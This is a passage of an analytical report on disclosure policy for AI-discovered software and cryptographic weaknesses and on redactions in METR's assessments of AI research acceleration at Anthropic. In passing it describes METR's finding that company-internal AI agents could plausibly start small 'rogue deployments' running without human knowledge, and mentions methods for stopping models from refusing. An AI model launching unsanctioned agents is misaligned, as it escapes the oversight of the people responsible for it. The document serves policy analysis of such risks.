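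Migration has another limitation. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, and a new algorithm can't protect a message that somebody has already recorded. Cryptographers often express the problem as an inequality. Suppose that messages must stay secret for x years, that migration takes y years, and that attackers will be able to read the old encryption in z years. Some messages will be exposed if:

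x + y > z

The difference, x + y − z, is the number of years of traffic at risk. The table uses invented figures to compare three policies for messages that must stay secret for ten years.

| Policy | Migration (y) | Attack possible (z) | Traffic exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 4 years | 8 years | 6 years' worth |
| Public warning, algorithm withheld | 2 years | 8 years | 4 years' worth |
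| Full publication | 1.5 years | 5 years | 6.5 years' worth |

Finishing the migration a year sooner has exactly the same benefit as delaying attackers by a year. The warning works best here because it speeds up defenders without helping attackers much, and full publication works worst because it helps attackers more than it speeds up defenders. Even under the best policy, four years' worth of traffic is exposed, including two years' worth that people have already sent.

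Defenders can mostly act without knowing which algorithm is weak. If they couldn't, the figures would favour full publication. An organisation that moves to the post-quantum standards replaces all its older public-key methods, including whichever ones are affected. Unusually, this fix doesn't reveal the flaw, whereas a software patch normally shows an attacker where it was. Secrecy mainly hurts organisations that can't replace everything soon and want to know what to replace first. The NSA suggested larger versions of established algorithms as a stopgap for some of these organisations.

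Such organisations also need to be able to replace whichever algorithm fails next. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) recommends building this ability into the migration, since cryptography is now developing faster than people are used to.

### Whether researchers should stop looking

In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) argues against slowing research to avoid discoveries that would be dangerous for years. Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure and closer coordination with security agencies, but distinguishes these from slowing research. Cryptography became strong through decades of people openly trying to break it. Nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries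 from making similar ones.

Anthropic and OpenAI quoted this argument in their statement. Both companies want to continue the research, and Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so all three have a stake in it. But the discoveries give the argument some support, since two companies with comparable models independently found weaknesses within months.

The support would be stronger if the companies had said whether they found the same weaknesses. If two independent searches find a and b weaknesses, with c in common, a rough estimate of the total is ab/c. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate animal populations. If each company had found four weaknesses and three matched, the estimated total would be about five, and they would have found nearly all of them. If only one matched, the estimate would be 16, and more than half would still be undiscovered. Similar models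 tend to find the same weaknesses, which makes the estimate too low. Still, the companies could publish the overlap at little risk, and it would help outsiders judge how urgent the migration is.

Goldwasser's argument works best against a permanent halt. A pause of several months could be useful even if adversaries eventually find a weakness, since it may only have to delay them while important systems migrate. A pause would also leave less for spies to steal, and VandeHei's article describes a fear among intelligence officials that China could steal the laboratories' work. But if American laboratories pause, defenders learn later about weaknesses that others may find anyway. Whether the benefits outweigh that harm depends on how far behind the other laboratories are, and the published estimates of that lag don't cover cryptographic research.

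The lattice papers are an example of the open scrutiny that Goldwasser has in mind. Anthropic shared the results with outside cryptographers on November 16 and published them two weeks later. Several of those cryptographers then joined the new 21-member Cryptography Incident Review Group, which assessed the work. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell told Shao that using the method would take something "like a computer much larger than the observable universe". Anthropic had little to gain from secrecy because there was no practical attack to delay, and publication let other researchers start studying the new ideas. Within a week, Anthropic published this AI-discovered weakness in cryptography and withheld another. The different treatment is reasonable if the withheld weakness is closer to practical use, but outsiders have to take the companies' and governments' word that it is.

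### The flaws found with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic handled Claude Mythos Preview in a more orderly way. It announced what the model could do and later published running totals of the software flaws the model had found, but gave only selected partners access. It reported individual flaws privately to maintainers and generally withheld the details until a patch was available or the usual 90-day deadline had passed.

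Coordinated disclosure works well for individual flaws. Mozilla, for example, could fix the flaws found in Firefox and send users an update. The details of a flaw are then of little use against anyone who has installed the update.

Every software maker needs to know that a model can discover flaws in bulk, including those whose code nobody has searched yet, so there is no single owner to report the finding to. It will stay true however many patches they write, so an embargo on it would have had no natural end. The embargo would also have been hard to keep, because maintainers who suddenly received hundreds of valid reports would have guessed where they came from. Governments now publish such general warnings themselves. In *Cyber chief*, Britain's NCSC warned that AI could uncover and exploit long-standing weaknesses, and called for urgent investment in resilience.

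Announcing the capability carried less risk because Anthropic controlled access to the model. That protection lasts only until someone else has a similar model, so maintainers needed to know that they had limited time.

#### Whether maintainers can keep up

Coordinated disclosure depends on maintainers being able to fix a flaw before the embargo ends. By May 22, open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic still had another 827 confirmed flaws to report, which brought the backlog to 1,282, or 17 times the number patched.

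The average repair time of two weeks makes this look better than it was, because it covers only the flaws that maintainers had already fixed. Those are likely to be the easy ones or the ones in well-run projects. If the other 455 took ten weeks each, the average for all 530 would be nearly nine weeks.

To clear 1,282 flaws in a year, maintainers would have to patch about 25 more flaws each week than Anthropic and others found. Large organisations can probably patch that fast, as companies have done with their own code, but small volunteer projects can't, at least without help, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

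Reporting flaws more slowly also carries a risk, because unreported flaws stay in the software. If each of the 827 flaws had a 1.5 percent chance of rediscovery within 90 days, others would find about 12 of them on average. At 5 percent, they would find about 41. Some of those finders would be helpful researchers, but an attacker needs only one flaw in the right program. An embargo that is sensible for each flaw is therefore much less reliable for the whole collection. The most useful thing a developer can do is send a tested patch with the report.

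### A rule for mixed findings

Both cases suggest splitting a finding into separate statements, usually the weakness itself, the method that found it and what the model can do, and then deciding about each one:

1. Withhold a statement only if publishing it would help attackers more than defenders. Tell the people who can make the repair, and name a date or event that will end the secrecy.
2. Publish what the model can do as soon as defenders can act on it, unless readers could work out the weakness from that statement alone.
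3. If they could, hold it back only while the most important repairs begin, and publish it in vaguer terms if that is enough to get other defenders started.

| Statement | Who needs it for a repair | When to publish |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in one program | Its maintainers | After a patch, or at the deadline |
| Mythos Preview can find serious flaws in bulk | Every software maker | At once |
| A weakness in a particular algorithm | Few people, since users can leave all the older methods | Once the most important systems have moved, or somebody else publishes it |
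| How the models found that weakness | Cryptographers checking newer algorithms | After a review on a fixed date |
| AI can find weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Everyone who has yet to migrate | As soon as there is advice to follow |

Anthropic's general announcement about Mythos Preview fits the rule well. There are so many programs that the announcement hardly narrowed an attacker's search for any one flaw, so Anthropic could publish it without revealing the individual flaws. The 827 flaws that Anthropic had confirmed but not reported fit less well, because the programs' maintainers could not begin repairs and no deadline was running. Under the rule, Anthropic should report the most dangerous of these first and set a date for the others, even if some maintainers would rather wait.

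Cryptography is a harder test of the rule because only a handful of algorithms protect most of the internet. Every reassurance the companies gave, such as that the weaknesses are mathematical and don't affect the post-quantum standards, also helped attackers narrow down which algorithms were affected. The NSA partly avoided this problem by telling operators to drop several methods at once without saying that any of them was broken. Defenders could act on that advice, while attackers still had to guess which methods, if any, were broken. The rule therefore supports withholding the names of the affected algorithms for now.

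The timing is harder to justify. The June order had already directed agencies to migrate, so defenders had advice to follow by the summer, when the private talks reportedly began. A vague public warning then might have persuaded more organisations to start migrating six months sooner. The government may have needed that time to confirm the results or protect the laboratories from spies, but it has not said so.

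The companies also gave no date for reconsidering what they withheld. They can't wait until the last old machine is gone, which may take until 2035 or longer. They could agree to a review in mid-2027, when they expect to have moved their own systems, and let a few members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group read the full results in confidence. The NSA has read at least some of the details, but it also breaks codes, so it should not be the only outsider deciding when the public may learn that a code is broken.

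## Which parts of a capability report can be withheld

A capability report can be split up much like the mixed findings about software and cryptography. Most reports contain a conclusion, usually that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, and the scores that support it. Testers get those scores from test questions, methods that draw out the ability (such as training the model not to refuse), and transcripts of the model's output. Some reports also contain evidence about how the developer built the model, or how much AI speeds up its own research.

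These layers are useful to different people, so a good reason for withholding one may not apply to another. The table lists roughly what each kind of reader gains.

| Layer | Attacker | Rival developer | Defender | Citizen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | A reason to try the model | Little, unless the result is surprising | A reason to prepare | Whether promised safeguards are due |
| Scores | Which tasks the model does reliably | A target to beat | How serious the danger is | How close the model came to the threshold |
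| Test questions | Sometimes, a list of the difficult steps | Material to train on | A test to run on other models | A way for experts to check the test |
| Methods | Ways around safeguards | Ways to get more from its own models | A realistic worst case | Whether the testers tried hard enough |
| Transcripts | Possibly the dangerous answers themselves | Text to imitate | Where exactly the model helps | Why the model succeeded or failed |
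| Building and research | Almost nothing | A great deal | How much time is left | Whether AI progress is speeding up |

### From the conclusion to the transcripts

Of all the parts of a capability report, developers have the least reason to withhold the conclusion. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but couldn't make them highly robust. An outside attacker can do little with this conclusion, but a legislator can learn from it that the companies need to monitor their own agents. However, METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers can't easily tell whether one is worse than the others.

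*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research group FAR.AI, recommends that developers at least disclose whether a model exceeds a danger threshold set in advance, and consider publishing the scores too.

Its case study, on models that are now old, shows why one score may not be enough. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70 to 75 percent of a set of chemistry questions correctly. When the researchers rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15 percent. Readers who saw only the first result would think the models equally dangerous. If they saw only the second, they wouldn't know how much o1 could help somebody who got past its safeguards.

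A score is also hard to interpret if nobody explains how it was produced. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* complains that Anthropic seemed to claim a fourfold productivity gain while publishing almost nothing about the survey behind it.

The chemistry questions in the case study came from WMDP, a dataset that tests for potentially dangerous knowledge with questions harmless enough not to trigger safety filters. Developers can publish questions like these fairly safely. The main risk is that competitors will train on them, deliberately or not, which would make later scores meaningless. Realistic questions about making a pathogen are more dangerous because they may show which steps experts find difficult. A developer could withhold those from the public and still let a government laboratory run them on other companies' models.

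It is harder to judge whether testers should withhold their methods. Testers who explain how they stopped a model from refusing may show an attacker how to do it. But without some explanation, readers can't tell whether a low score means the model lacked the ability or the testers failed to bring it out. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* criticises Anthropic for testing "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without clearly defining the term.

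One compromise is to describe the method but withhold the materials needed to run it. METR's August 2026 report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, included an appendix on METR's methods but not its prompts or code (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*).

Transcripts carry the most risk in biology, because they may contain the instructions that safeguards are meant to block. Competitors can also train on them, especially if they include the model's reasoning. For other risks, even short extracts can help readers see why a model behaved as it did. METR left some longer extracts of the model's reasoning out of its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5. Sato, a METR staff member, later listed this and two other cuts in an online comment and wrote that none had affected METR's conclusions.

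Evidence about how a developer built a model is the hardest kind for outsiders to see. When Anthropic explained the jump in Claude Mythos Preview's abilities, it attributed the gains it could identify to human researchers, but conceded that its most direct evidence for this was also the hardest to substantiate publicly.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to study that layer from inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending on October 29, did the work of roughly 2.5 full-time staff, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

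*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included measures of the main stages of training, the computing power used in each, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR called the access unprecedented. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could still decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

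Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were quite uncertain and would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

The benchmark evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

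The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa writes that METR thought most of them fitted about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because the figures for Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

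METR also had to work out what caused the acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. Taken literally, that means AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without it. METR called this judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the answer.

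In informal polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these estimates little weight. As Brinsa points out, someone who can now set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it cut a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

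According to Mowshowitz, the cuts included METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from accelerating further. Readers know METR found no clear bottleneck but can't check the analysis behind that conclusion.

### Public and private wording in the August report

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report. The main issue was a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two conditions:

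1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. The automation of research by AI is a plausible cause, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

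METR had also read a private version of the August report, and Brinsa describes how it differed from the public one. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private version, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

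The public sentence was defensible, since Anthropic thought the true figure was probably below two. But it made an uncertain judgment about a threshold sound definite. Secrecy can't explain the definite wording, because a competitor gains nothing from learning that the figure is close to two.

In early November, Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, the company said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. People who had relied on the public wording in August had little reason to expect this within three months.

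### Slowing competitors as a reason for secrecy

Anthropic said its cuts to METR's assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The people who could use a chart of Anthropic's training efficiency are competitors doing lawful research. A terrorist could do almost nothing with it, so the cuts aren't about misuse in the ordinary sense. They also have little to do with facility security, because the withheld evidence doesn't reveal a weakness at any site.

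The closest precedent is probably the graphite measurement of 1940. But American physicists withheld that result from an expected wartime enemy, while Anthropic is withholding its evidence from commercial competitors.

There is still a serious case for the redactions. If AI is already advancing too fast for safety research and governments to keep up, anything that speeds up other developers is harmful, even if those developers are careful and obey the law. And while most readers of a paper on pathogens couldn't apply its findings, METR's readers include well-funded laboratories with the staff and chips to try a new method quickly.

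Even a small leak could matter. If the redacted details gave a competitor working at Anthropic's old pace just a tenth of Anthropic's extra speed, after a year it would be about a month further ahead than it would have been otherwise. Several competitors might gain as much, and each would put pressure on the others to hurry.

Anthropic has acted to some extent as if it believes this. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Cotra notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

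But a company interested only in profit would make the same redactions. Anthropic again cited misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons for withholding safety information in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published three weeks before METR's assessment, and gave "compute or training information" as an example of commercially sensitive information. The reason it gave METR would cover much of the same information, but there the company presented publication as dangerous rather than merely costly. Brinsa, citing the Associated Press, reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's scaling policy, argued both that the details were commercially sensitive and that they could show other laboratories how to go faster.

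An October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, seems to count in Anthropic's favour. It examined a different part of the August report, about models acting against their developers' intentions. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it made no redactions. This might mean that the company cuts what would help competitors but not what might embarrass it. However, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, so they had far fewer secrets to reveal than the team that spent eleven weeks inside the company.

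Anthropic also let METR publish the conclusion, which could encourage competitors to automate more of their research. If the company had cared only about avoiding acceleration, it might have withheld that too. Publishing it was the better choice because the public needs to know it and competitors had probably guessed it. Mowshowitz thought the result was consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying.

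How Anthropic treats readers who don't compete with it is a better test of its motives. If the company only wants to keep its methods from other developers, it has little reason to refuse the full text to legislators who can keep it confidential. Mowshowitz, following a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, wants Congress to subpoena the full text.

### What secrecy costs a warning

Keeping a reactor's patrol schedule secret doesn't make it less effective, but withholding the evidence for a warning makes the warning less useful, because a warning works only if people believe it.

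It is hard to tell from the evidence so far whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values above and below two. Its baseline may also be too low, because Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a time before late 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If that rate was 10 percent above METR's baseline, the estimate falls from 1.9 to about 1.7. The second condition, that AI plausibly caused the acceleration, is even harder to check because outsiders can't see some of the evidence METR used to compare explanations.

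Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That reading is reasonable, but an equally careful reader could argue from the same text that Anthropic had not.

The redactions may also make the warning look weaker than it is. Mowshowitz infers that the benchmark trend is only the part of the case that METR was allowed to make, and that the full case is stronger. If so, a sceptic who prefers the estimate of 1.4 may be wrong despite reasoning sensibly from the public evidence. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

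The published conclusions did persuade some people. After reading them, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, became much more confident that AI would soon fully automate AI research, and moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. Whether it keeps accelerating depends partly on whether researchers run short of computing power for experiments. Davidson reasoned that the strongest claims about this limit are wrong, because progress had already roughly doubled in speed without such a shortage holding it back, but thought that one could still appear later. The redacted analysis might have helped to settle whether it will.

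Evidence also lets outsiders find mistakes. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted one missing survey response as a negative answer. Someone who read only Anthropic's summary of the survey could not have found this error. METR also criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. It wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion of very low risk based on the evidence in the original report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

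Secrecy can hold back safety work at other companies. Cotra argues that developers learn about one another's safety practices mainly from public documents, because sharing details with competitors in private is legally and socially difficult. A company that cuts technical detail to avoid helping its competitors may therefore also cut safety methods that it would want them to copy. Cotra adds that publication brings in scientists who don't profit from faster progress and lets people judge whether an evaluator did a good job, but accepts that evaluators will have to allow some redactions to protect intellectual property.

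Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions, but accepts them if Anthropic would not otherwise have allowed the assessment. This is a fair defence of METR's decision to publish, since even a heavily redacted assessment gave the public more information than the August report had, but it is a weaker defence of any particular redaction.

### Partial remedies

A redaction summary lets readers see whether a company cut anything and whether the cuts affected the conclusions. In its report on the four companies, METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. With this information, readers can separate conclusions supported by public evidence from those they must take on trust.

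METR acknowledged weaknesses in that arrangement. It decided for itself which redactions were important enough to mention. Any company could leave silently before approving the use of its non-public information. METR also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, partly because it depends on good relationships with the companies.

A redaction summary may also omit evidence that was never in the document. In its updated review of the February risk report, METR noted that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. Yet the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring, and METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A summary would be more informative if it listed the main evidence behind each conclusion, including evidence the company never planned to publish.

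Outside reviewers can judge the redactions if they see the unredacted text. METR had both the redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. In 2026 the public learned about the August report's softer private wording only because METR had read it and could describe the difference.

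However, readers then have to trust one small organisation instead of the company. METR's own team disagreed about the pace of progress at Anthropic. If a second group examined the same evidence separately, readers could see how much the answer depended on who was judging. This would take some of Anthropic's staff time, but it would reveal nothing more to competitors as long as the second group kept the same information confidential.

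Delayed release works better when the concern is speeding up competitors than it does for most other reasons for secrecy, because that danger fades. Pathogen synthesis instructions remain dangerous, but a training method can't speed up competitors who already use it or have something better. Open-weight models are roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If training methods spread at a similar speed, which nobody has measured, Anthropic could probably release much of the redacted evidence within a year.

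The delay would still make the evidence less useful. At 1.9 times its old pace, Anthropic makes as much progress in six months as it used to make in more than eleven, so by then readers would be checking a claim about models that the company had probably replaced. But they could find out whether Anthropic and METR had judged the evidence well, and a company that expected such a check would have a reason to word its next report more carefully. Anthropic could set a release date for evidence that it withholds only to avoid helping competitors, and keep anything useful to an attacker secret for longer.
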